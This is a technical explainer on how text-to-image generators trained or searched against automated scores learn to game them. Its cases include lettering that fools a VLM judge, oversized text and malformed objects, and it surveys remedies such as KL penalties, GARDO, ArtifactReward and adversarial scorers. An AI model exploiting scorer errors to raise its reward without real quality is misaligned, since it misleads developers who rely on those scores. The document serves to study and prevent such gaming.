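These numbers come from different generators and tasks, so they are only a rough guide. They also leave out the compute used to generate pictures, which matters most when scoring is fast and cheap. Using a surrogate to save score calls makes little sense for file size, which takes milliseconds to compute, but a great deal of sense for a paid VLM or a human judge.

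Users' access to the generator can limit their choice of method, whatever their budget. Training needs the weights, and search methods more complex than best-of-N need at least a way to set the noise. A company that offers its generator only as an online service usually doesn't let customers change either, which leaves best-of-N.

Search is the better choice for a property that somebody wants once, such as seven apples on one book cover. Best-of-16 should come first, and more elaborate searches only if it fails. Training becomes worthwhile when every picture should have the property, such as correct spelling in a tool that makes shop signs, and the tool has to make thousands of pictures or deliver them in seconds. Even then, a prompt that succeeds 20% of the time may not need training, because 16 images nearly always include a success.

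Search and preference tuning also work together. In the PickScore test on SDXL, tuning alone raised the median from 0.222 to 0.226. The best of 1,440 pictures scored 0.246 with the tuned generator and 0.243 with the original, so most of the gain from tuning remained after a very large search.

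## How generators raise the score without making better images

Search and training both favour pictures with high scores. A picture can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and a simple sum separates the two:

$$r(x, c) = q(x, c) + e(x, c)$$

Here q is the quality the developer wants, on the same scale as the score, and e is the error. Nobody can measure q directly, or developers would use it as the score. But the sum helps explain how a scorer can be right about nearly every ordinary picture and still fail once a generator is optimised against it.

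Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures for the prompt "four giraffes". For 990 of them, the score matches the quality: 600 score 5, 300 score 7 and 90 score 8. The other ten show deformed giraffes and have a quality of 2, but they score 9.

| Pictures kept, by score | Average score | Average quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.84 | 0.07 |
| Top 400 | 7.28 | 7.10 | 0.18 |
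| Top 100 | 8.10 | 7.40 | 0.70 |
| Top 10 | 9.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 |

Moderate selection works well here. Keeping the top 100 raises the average quality by more than 1.5 points, although one picture in ten is now deformed. Keeping the top 10 leaves only deformed giraffes. The average score rises at every step, so it can't be used to detect when selection has gone too far.

Ordinary noise in the scores doesn't have this effect. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the expected quality of a picture that scores r is

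$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \bar q + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(r - \bar r)$$

where the bars mark averages. If the errors vary half as much as the quality, every extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality, however hard one selects. Quality drops at the top when a few pictures have far larger errors than a normal distribution would produce, as the deformed giraffes do.

Small changes compound during training, so image quality can seem to drop suddenly. Suppose each update raises the odds of a deformed picture by 10%. Starting from 1%, deformed pictures make up only 9% of the output after 24 updates, and a developer who looks at a dozen samples then may well see nothing wrong. After 49 updates, more than half of the pictures are deformed.

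### Omission and misreading

The error has two causes, which call for different repairs. Let r* be the score that the same rule would give if every network in the scorer interpreted the picture correctly. Then

$$e = \underbrace{(r^* - q)}_{\text{omission}} + \underbrace{(r - r^*)}_{\text{misreading}}$$

A developer can tell whether the rule or the detector is at fault by applying the rule by hand. Suppose the detector counts four giraffes. If a person also counts four, but the giraffes have no heads, the rule omits something and a better detector won't help. If the person counts three, the detector has miscounted.

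The program measures file size perfectly, so a file-size reward fails only because of what it leaves out. When Black and colleagues kept rewarding large files, the generator eventually produced high-frequency noise, because random pixels compress even worse than fur or grass. The clearest sign of this failure is a score that approaches the file size of random pixels, which a developer can measure before training. A separate check for the animal in the prompt would also fail more and more often.

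Black and colleagues also trained a generator on prompts of the form "n animals", with LLaVA as the judge. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". A person would be unlikely to describe that picture as six turtles, but LLaVA misread the lettering as evidence of the number.

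Researchers call this a typographic attack, and they knew of it from work on image classifiers. Some of the generator's pictures presumably contained stray lettering, those whose lettering resembled a number scored slightly higher, and training made them more common. The spelling stayed poor because better spelling wasn't needed to raise the score. Lettering that the prompt didn't request is a sign of this problem, and ordinary text-recognition software can detect it. LLaVA is an old model and the published evidence is one example picture, so this case shows that a frozen VLM can be gamed in training but not how often it happens.

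### One generator trained on four scores

Hong and colleagues show more fully how training on a score affects other measures. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, an open one-billion-parameter generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of four scores: the preference predictor HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, ORM (a VLM fine-tuned to check images against prompts), and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. During each run they tracked eight measures, including the scores used in training.

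| Trained on | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and the aesthetic score | Measures of composition and of match to the prompt |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a predictor of image quality |
| ORM | Its own score | HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both scores, moderately and more steadily | No clear fall, but colours stayed oversaturated |

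None of the four runs used PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward for training, and none consistently raised any of these scores. So the generator improved on the score it was trained on and on related ones, but not in general.

The images changed in ways that fit the scores. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes with the objects in the middle. Malformed objects appeared with all four scores. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body with a bear's head.

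A score can miss the same flaw for different reasons. A detector that labels a bent racket as a racket is working correctly, but it doesn't measure whether the racket has the right shape. HPS is meant to predict human preferences, so if it doesn't give a lower score to a bent racket that people would dislike, its prediction is wrong.

Another result from the same experiment seems to contradict this. Hong and colleagues also tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o's grades for the realism of the images rose under all four scores.

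| Trained on | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 1B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original generator) | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.379 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.612 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.440 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.506 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.676 |

The two findings can both be true. The evidence for damaged objects is mainly example pictures, with no count of damaged images before and after training. Hong and colleagues did build a damage detector, but they report only that its score didn't improve meaningfully during training. That shows that training didn't remove the damage, but it doesn't show that training caused it. The fall in DeQA adds little evidence, because DeQA did no better than chance at telling damaged images from clean ones.

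The smaller generator was also poor to begin with. A recognisable cow with an extra leg can look more realistic than a vague one. The larger generator already drew recognisable objects, so it had less to gain, which may be why its realism fell under both HPS and the detector. GPT-4o may also miss some damage, as other VLMs do.

The case for calling these results gaming varies by run. It is strongest for HPS on the larger generator, where aesthetics rose by 0.10 while realism fell by 0.07 and prompt consistency fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.416. For the detector on the smaller generator, realism rose from 0.355 to 0.410, so it would be odd to say the pictures simply got worse.

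### Letters that the reader corrects

Text scores can be gamed, even though a word is either spelled correctly or not, because the network that transcribes the text is biased toward real words. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that text-recognition models and VLMs transcribe a letter with a missing or extra stroke as the intended letter, and that they skip badly blurred text.

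Reading malformed letters as correct ones inflates the score. If the E in OPEN lacks its middle bar and the reader still returns OPEN, the sign scores 1. Skipping blurred text inflates the score only when the prompt didn't ask for that text, such as gibberish on a background poster. If the reader skips a word that the prompt asked for, the score falls, as it should.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether existing models notice malformed characters. They counted a result as right if the reported number of malformed characters was close to the true number. Their measure, F1, combines the share of reports that were right with the share of cases the model found, and a perfect score is 1. On English images, three text readers scored 0, GPT-5 scored 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.11. The zeros are a little unfair to the text readers, which have no way to mark a letter as malformed. GPT-5 and Gemini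 were told to mark malformed characters, so their results are more worrying, although newer models may do better.

Generators trained with a plain text reader mostly didn't draw malformed letters that the reader accepts, though one would expect them to. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to mark malformed characters and used it as a scorer to measure letter quality, roughly the share of characters without a defect. They trained each of three generators twice with Flow-GRPO, once on the output of a plain text reader and once on their own scorer.

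| Generator | Letter quality before training | Trained with a plain text reader | Trained with their own scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.671 | 0.940 | 0.959 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.672 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

Most of the improvement comes from the plain reader, even when a competing scorer measures it. The last column is less reliable than the middle one because its scorer was also used to train the generator. A likely explanation for the improvement is that the reader corrects small defects but fails on large ones, so well-formed letters still score higher on average. The reader's mistakes made the score less sensitive to defects without rewarding them.

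Some defects remain, however. If 2.4% of characters are malformed and the defects are independent, a 50-character sign will contain at least one malformed character 70% of the time. Qwen-Image still drew wavy, distorted lines in long paragraphs after training on the plain reader. The text score won't reveal such defects if the reader corrects them, so a developer has to enlarge some of the letters to check for them.

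Including the text-recognition model's confidence in the score may help. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) trains a different type of generator on a score that gives less weight to words PaddleOCR reads with low confidence. The published samples show fewer malformed and extra characters after training, but the paper includes no comparison with a score that ignores confidence.

### Text that fills the picture

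A more visible problem with text scores is oversized text. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev on a text-recognition model's score and found that Flow-GRPO made the words larger and straighter until they dominated the image. In one example, a map turned into a giant banner and lost all its geographical detail.

Both causes of error apply here. The rule doesn't score the rest of the scene, so a sign that fills the picture scores as well as one on a shop front. The text reader also handles slanted text poorly. In one picture, slanted words that looked correct to a human scored only 0.50. Such low scores push the generator towards flat, frontal lettering.

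To check whether people noticed, Wang and colleagues showed 20 sets of four images to 21 people, who picked the best image in each set for text accuracy, match to the prompt and overall quality. The images came from the original generator, two stages of a Flow-GRPO run and a generator trained with Wang and colleagues' method, which learns from rankings of images made in advance.

| Generator | Text reader's score | Chosen for text | Chosen for match to prompt | Chosen for quality |
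|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier stage | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later stage | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between the three tuned generators | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

When the score rose from 0.87 to 0.95, people found the text about as accurate as before, but votes for quality fell by more than half. Most of the early gain seems to have come from better spelling, and much of the later gain from making correct words easier for the automated reader to transcribe. The exact percentages are unreliable because the test used only 20 prompts, and Wang and colleagues had an interest in showing Flow-GRPO at a disadvantage, but the difference in quality is large.

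Two generators with the same text score of 0.87 received very different quality votes, so how much a generator games a score depends partly on the training method and its settings. A developer can detect this kind of gaming with little extra work by checking whether text covers a growing share of the image during training, because many text-recognition models also return the position of each word.

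### Judges that check only the prompt

When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on GenEval's rules for objects, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.89, but its images became almost flat drawings. They then used UnifiedReward, a fine-tuned VLM, to grade the images from 1 to 5.

| Training score and generator | Match to the prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: original | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 |
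| Text: Flow-GRPO at 0.87 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Text: Flow-GRPO at 0.95 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 |
| GenEval: original | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| GenEval: Flow-GRPO at 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
| GenEval: Flow-GRPO at 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |

On the text task, the grade for matching the prompt eventually fell because the prompts describe whole scenes, which were disappearing from the images. On GenEval, the grade kept rising while the images lost detail. GenEval's prompts, such as "a photo of a wine glass and a bear", don't specify a background, so a flat drawing of both objects matches perfectly.

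No generator here was trained on UnifiedReward, so this isn't a case of gaming a VLM judge, but it does show what would probably happen if one were. Asking even a very good VLM only whether an image matches a short prompt leaves nearly as much unchecked as using a detector does. Longer prompts include more details for the VLM to check.

The grades for coherence and style fell slightly in both tasks. Between the original generator and the later stage of the text run, coherence fell by 0.05 points, while the share of people who chose the picture for its quality fell from 33% to 8%. A developer who waits for a sharp drop in a VLM's grade may therefore notice the loss of quality too late.

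Training on a VLM's judgement may still do less harm than training on some other scores. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, training on ORM gave higher realism than training on HPS or Grounding DINO alone at both model sizes, but it also produced duplicated and distorted objects.

### Whether rules are easier to game than trained rewards

A hand-written rule covers much less than a reward model trained on human preferences, which can make it easier to game. A spelling score, for example, can't penalise an ugly picture. But a trained reward model can also have errors that nobody wrote into it, and the generator can learn to exploit them.

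Hong and colleagues' experiment provides the closest direct comparison between HPS and Grounding DINO, using the same generator and training prompts for both. HPS was less stable. Their plots for it stop at 1,200 steps because its measures began to collapse soon afterwards, while Grounding DINO's own score rose steadily over about 3,000 steps. On WISE, HPS gave higher realism with the smaller generator and lower realism with the larger one.

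Comparing HPS and the detector by number of training steps favors the detector, however, because its scores are often tied, which leaves many groups without a training signal. A thousand steps on HPS may therefore change the generator more than a thousand steps on the detector. A fairer test would compare the two after each had changed the generator by the same amount.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and, separately, on a text reader's score. Twelve evaluators compared the results with the original generator's images on 100 prompts for each score. They judged that training on PickScore lowered image quality, and that training on the text score lowered both image quality and aesthetics. This slightly favours PickScore, the trained reward, but the two runs used different prompts, and only PickScore is meant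 to reward attractive pictures.

Trained rewards can also fail quickly. Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward with four prompts. For "four wolves in the park", the score from a second model, the LAION aesthetics predictor, began to drop within 25,000 scored images. They didn't consider the decline severe, and the only evidence for it is the LAION predictor, which also makes mistakes.

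None of these experiments compares a rule with a trained reward for the same property. Zhu and colleagues' work on text comes closest. In one test on FLUX.1-dev, they kept the rule for matching words and replaced only the ordinary text reader with their fine-tuned one. Letter quality rose from 0.976 to 0.984, and the match with the requested words rose from 0.644 to 0.702. Both scores come from the fine-tuned reader, so they probably overstate its advantage.

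On three existing benchmarks with their own text scores, the complete version of the trained scorer clearly beat the plain reader on two (0.845 to 0.754 and 0.811 to 0.736) and tied on the third. That version also used a better matching rule and a separate term for letter quality, so the gains can't all be attributed to fine-tuning. It also needed about 1.4 million annotated or synthetic training samples, which is a lot of work for anyone who chose a text reader to avoid training a reward model.

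The claim that rules are easier to game remains a reasonable guess because none of these studies ran the comparison needed to test it. That comparison would train a model on human ratings of spelling alone, tune one generator on that model and another on a text reader, and have people judge the whole picture. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it is more useful to ask what kind of error a score has. Their fine-tuned reader misreads far fewer letters, but they report that training on text scores alone inevitably harms aesthetics and image quality, so they add PickScore and an aesthetic score to limit this harm.

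## Keeping the generator from gaming the score

A developer can limit gaming by adding PickScore and an aesthetic score, as Zhu and colleagues did. Other options are to penalise the generator for moving away from its original version, stop training early, retrain the scorer, or train a separate generator for each score.

### A penalty for moving away from the original generator

Flow-GRPO's objective includes a KL penalty, which makes an update less attractive the more it changes the original generator's denoising steps. With the random sampler, both versions draw the next array from normal distributions with the same spread, so the divergence depends only on the distance between the two centres. For a step of size δ,

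$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\delta} = \frac{\delta}{2}\,k_t^2\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2, \qquad k_t = \frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{(1-t)\,\sigma_t}{2t}$$

where $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the directions that the current and original versions predict from the same noisy array. The program needs one extra prediction per step, from the original weights, and no extra pictures.

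With Flow-GRPO's noise setting, $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, the factor $k_t^2$ becomes $(a/2 + 1/a)^2\,(1-t)/t$. For steps of equal size, the penalty for the same gap between the two directions is 81 times as large at t = 0.1, near the end of sampling, as at t = 0.9. Early steps mostly settle the layout and late steps the fine detail. The generator can therefore move a giraffe fairly freely but is much less free to change the texture of its coat, which may be one reason the penalty works well for object prompts.

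Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three scores, with and without the penalty. The last four columns show ratings of pictures generated from DrawBench's prompts.

| Training score | KL penalty | Result on that score | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
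| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

On GenEval and text, the penalty preserved nearly all the image quality and lowered the final score by at most 0.01. All four quality measures show this, but they are learned scorers. DeQA responds to low-level faults such as distortion and texture damage, and in Hong and colleagues' test it failed to distinguish clean objects from malformed ones. The table is therefore good evidence that the penalty prevents noisy, degraded pictures, but weaker evidence that it prevents malformed objects, such as sheep without heads.

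Training on PickScore didn't lower quality even without the penalty, probably because PickScore overlaps with the other measures. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. The penalty prevented this. None of the columns shows the loss of variety, because each score rates one picture at a time, so a developer has to compare several pictures for the same prompt to detect it.

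Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight β to 0.04 for GenEval and text and 0.01 for PickScore, to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. They acknowledge that some prompts still lead to gaming and that training takes longer.

The extra time can be considerable. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, stopped their GenEval runs after 2,000 steps, when the score was 0.94 without a penalty and 0.81 with β = 0.01. In a separate counting task, the same number of steps raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, but only to 0.56 with β = 0.01 and 0.41 with β = 0.04. These results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, who allowed for longer training, but a developer with a fixed budget may have to accept a lower score.

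### Stopping early

A developer can also save versions of the generator during training and keep the last good one. Black and colleagues did this and suggested that a KL penalty may be equivalent, but Liu and colleagues report that it isn't.

The two claims rest on different evidence. Black and colleagues did not test a penalty, but took the suggestion from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on language models. Liu and colleagues plotted training curves with and without the penalty on all three tasks. With it, the generator eventually reached as high a score as without the penalty and kept its image quality.

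The final GenEval results can't settle whether the penalty is equivalent to early stopping. The runs with and without the penalty both scored 0.95, but their DeQA scores for image quality were 4.01 and 2.77. The run without the penalty may have reached 0.95 early and deteriorated afterwards, in which case stopping it at the right moment would have preserved much of the image quality. The claim that the two remedies differ therefore depends on the training curves.

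The text runs by He and colleagues give some support for this. After 600 steps, a run with no penalty and a run with their selective penalty both scored 0.92. On the preference predictor HPSv3, the first scored 8.32 and the second 9.75, compared with 9.70 for the original generator. The second run also included a reward for variety, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

There is also reason to expect stopping early and adding a penalty to give different results. Stopping early keeps every change made so far in training, including those that did not improve the score. A penalty counts against every change, so it favours those that raise the score enough to outweigh the penalty. Still, stopping early requires only some storage and a judge other than the training score, so there is little reason not to do it as well.

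### Penalising only suspicious pictures

A plain penalty also holds the generator back on pictures that deserve their high scores. GARDO penalises only about 10% of each batch, choosing the pictures that the training score rates much more highly than other scorers do. Let w be the share of the batch that a picture beats on a given score. With r as the training score and $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_K$ as the other scorers, the program calculates

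$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w\big(\hat r_k(x)\big)$$

He and colleagues used two other scorers, the LAION aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. If a sign beats 95% of the batch on spelling but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, U is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and the sign probably gets the penalty. If it instead beats 80% on aesthetics and 70% on ImageReward, U is 0.20, and it probably gets no penalty.

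GARDO makes two further changes. It replaces the reference version with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates, so the penalty doesn't tie the generator to its starting point. It also uses the image network DINOv3 to measure each picture's distance from the most similar picture in its group. It multiplies positive advantages by this distance, so a near copy of another good picture gets only a small advantage. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad picture gains nothing from being unusual.

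The table shows results after 2,000 steps on GenEval and 600 steps on text. Variety is the average distance between pictures for the same prompt.

| Method | GenEval run: score | HPSv3 | Variety | Text run: score | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| No penalty, advantages not divided by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
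| The same with a plain penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without the variety weights | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

The generator learned about as fast with GARDO as without a penalty and kept much more of its quality, though on GenEval its HPSv3 score was still below the original generator's. Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates tiny differences between scores, and leaving that step out helped a little and had almost no downside.

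He and colleagues also trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects and tested them on ten. The original generator's accuracy was 0.01. After training, accuracy was 0.38 with GARDO, 0.28 with no penalty and 0.09 with a plain penalty of β = 0.04. A strong plain penalty can thus keep a generator from learning to do things its original version couldn't.

The selection is only as good as the other scorers. In Hong and colleagues' test, the aesthetics predictor preferred the damaged image more often than the clean one, so this pair of scorers is weak at detecting malformed objects. Replacing the reference version also allows quality to keep slipping. When He and colleagues continued the text run to 1,400 steps, the text score rose to 0.96 and HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

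### Combining scores

GARDO uses the other scorers only to decide which pictures to penalise. A combined score makes them part of the goal:

$$r(x, c) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x, c)$$

A weighted sum lets the generator offset a loss on one score with a gain on another. He et al. tested a sum of 0.8 times the text score and 0.1 times each of the aesthetic score and ImageReward. If the aesthetic score keeps its usual scale of 1 to 10 and the ImageReward scores are equal, a sign misspelled "OPFN" with an aesthetic score of 7 ties with one that correctly reads "OPEN" with an aesthetic score of 5. Spelling improved much more slowly with this sum than with GARDO.

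Adding more scores can undo earlier gains. In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added four scores one after another while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO.

| Scores in the training | GenEval | Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GenEval and text | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GenEval, text and PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GenEval, text, PickScore and DeQA | 0.73 | 0.83 |

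Fang and colleagues blame conflicting updates. A small change Δθ in the weights changes another ability $J_k$ by about $\nabla J_k \cdot \Delta\theta$, which is negative when the two goals require opposing changes to the weights. Training on GenEval alone slightly improved the text, so goals don't always conflict. The table leaves out the generator's gains on PickScore and DeQA, so it shows how much adding them lowered the other scores but not whether the gains outweighed those losses.

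A second score helps only with flaws it measures. Neither HPS nor Grounding DINO reliably penalises damage, so combining them didn't get rid of malformed objects.

### A score for visible damage

Hong and colleagues therefore built a score for damage, ArtifactReward, from about 200 labelled images. The scorer is a frozen VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of both answers:

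$$r_{\text{artifact}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Tuning changes only the instruction. The procedure starts with the question "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" and finds labelled images that the VLM gets wrong. It then analyses the errors, rewrites the instruction and keeps the versions that make the correct labels most probable. One resulting instruction has the VLM check for irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, but disregard deliberate artistic styles.

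On the 202 pairs of clean and damaged images, ArtifactReward preferred the clean image 161 times and tied twice, for an accuracy of 0.80. The best existing scorer reached 0.68. If the images used for tuning overlap with these pairs, 0.80 overstates ArtifactReward's accuracy. The WISE results are more useful because GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, graded those images. Each cell shows the grade before and after Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the training score.

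| Trained on | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

Realism rose in every case, and on the larger generator it ended well above the original 0.547 in all four runs. Aesthetic grades fell in three of the four 7B runs, most where HPS was part of the score. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less saturated colours, so it may not be a real loss.

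Like a trained reward model, ArtifactReward depends on human labels, which determine the VLM's instruction, but it needs very few of them and leaves the VLM's weights unchanged. The VLM still gave wrong answers on 39 of the 202 pairs, so over a long enough run the generator could presumably start producing damage that the VLM misses.

### Using good images as a reference

A KL penalty also ties the generator to the original version's faults. Real images, like those in Lee and colleagues' training loss, provide a different anchor. For a flow model, the same idea would give

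$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2$$

where $x_0$ is a real image, $x_1$ is noise and γ sets the weight of the second term. The developer needs a set of captioned images and has to choose γ. Lee and colleagues' results come from Stable Diffusion v1.5, so they say little about how much the extra term would help a current model.

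Mao and colleagues put the good images into the scorer instead. In their adversarial method, the generator trains on PickScore as usual. When its pictures start to score higher on average than a set of reference images, the program takes this as a sign of gaming and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to tell the two sets apart:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log R_\phi(x_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - R_\phi(x_{\text{gen}})\big)\big]$$

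Here $R_\phi$ is the scorer, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference image and $x_{\text{gen}}$ is a generated one. If the generator has raised its score by using garish colours that the references lack, the retrained scorer should give images with those colours lower scores. Spelling rules have no weights to retrain, so for text Mao and colleagues combine the text score with a measure of similarity to a reference image.

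The adversarial method's final scores were almost the same as Flow-GRPO's, with a PickScore of 22.78 compared with 22.82, and 0.91 on text for both. Human evaluators preferred its pictures to Flow-GRPO's in 70.0% of comparisons for image quality after training on PickScore, and in 85.3% for aesthetics after training on text. Compared with the original generator, there was still some loss of image quality after PickScore training and of aesthetics after text training.

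Mao and colleagues also compared their method with Flow-GRPO plus a KL penalty, which reached only 21.84 on PickScore and 0.80 on text. This comparison probably understates how well the penalty can work, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.92 on text using one with a related generator.

In another version, the whole score comes from a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The classifier learns to separate reference images from generated ones. It never checks spelling or counts objects, but text accuracy still rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, presumably because the reference images have more accurate text and object counts than the original generator's images.

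The adversarial method still requires training a scorer, which the developer set out to avoid. The scorer is trained on where each image came from rather than on human preferences, so nobody has to compare pictures. But the reference images then determine what counts as good. Mao and colleagues made theirs with Qwen-Image, so their generator learned to resemble another generator, including any flaws in its images. When they used anime pictures instead, their generator produced anime.

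### Training specialists and merging them

Fang and colleagues avoid the conflict between scores by training a separate specialist on each one with Flow-GRPO. They then train a single student generator to imitate all the specialists.

1. The student starts from a merger of the specialists' weights, or from ordinary training on their pictures.
2. It generates pictures with the random sampler, so it learns from its own mistakes as well as from the specialists' successes.
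3. A fixed rule sends each prompt to one specialist. A sign prompt goes to the text specialist, for example.
4. At every denoising step, training moves the student's predicted direction towards that specialist's.

The last step measures the student's distance from the specialist with the same closed form as the KL penalty, which measures distance from the original generator. The student therefore gets a correction at every denoising step, while Flow-GRPO gives one score for the whole picture. Another teacher, not tied to any task, guides the student on all prompts to protect image quality.

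The student reached 0.92 on GenEval and 0.94 on text, an average of 0.93, while Flow-GRPO on mixed scores levelled off at about 0.79. Fang and colleagues report that image quality and preference scores held up. The method requires a full training run for each specialist before the student's training begins. It also doesn't correct a specialist that has learned to game its score, because the student would copy that behavior. Each specialist therefore still needs one of the other remedies.

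### Which remedy to try first

A sensible order starts with the remedies that take the least work and leaves retraining the scorer until last.

1. Save versions of the generator throughout every run, and rate them with a judge that isn't part of the training score. If the training score rises while the judge's rating falls, go back to the last version before the fall.
2. If quality falls before the score is high enough to be useful, or if pictures for the same prompt begin to look alike, add a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues' values of β are a reasonable start. If scores within a group are nearly equal, stop dividing the advantages by their standard deviation.
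3. If one particular flaw keeps coming back, such as bent tennis rackets, add a score that measures it. For damaged objects, a frozen VLM with a tuned instruction is a good candidate.
4. If the pictures stay good but the training score levels off well below the target, train for longer, then try GARDO's selective penalty.
5. If every added score lowers the earlier ones, train specialists and merge them.
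6. If people still dislike the pictures but can't name a flaw to measure, collect reference images that they do like. Add those images to the training loss first, and retrain the scorer against them only if that fails.

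## Judging whether the finished generator improved

A developer who has taken these precautions still has to find out whether the generator, which now scores well, makes better pictures. The training score isn't enough to show this, because it also rises when the scorer's error grows. A scorer not used in training makes errors too, but training hasn't pushed the generator towards them, so the score it gives is better evidence of quality. It loses this advantage if it makes the same errors as the training scorer.

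A held-out judge also becomes less reliable the more a developer uses it to choose between versions. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that scoring one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with one image per prompt, has a random error of about 1.3 points out of 100. If a developer saves 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, luck alone will make it look about 2.4 points better than average. The final score should therefore come from a different judge than the one used to pick the version.

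### New prompts

The easiest check is to keep the same scorer and change the prompts. Liu and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on Flow-GRPO, each further from the training data than the last.

They first trained the generator on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others. GenEval accuracy on the new objects rose from 0.64 to 0.90. The position score rose from 0.26 to 0.84 and the attribute binding score from 0.47 to 0.77, somewhat below the main run's 0.99 and 0.86. The generator had evidently learned to place and colour objects beyond those in its training set. The test can't reveal the detector's errors, because the same detector scored the training and test images.

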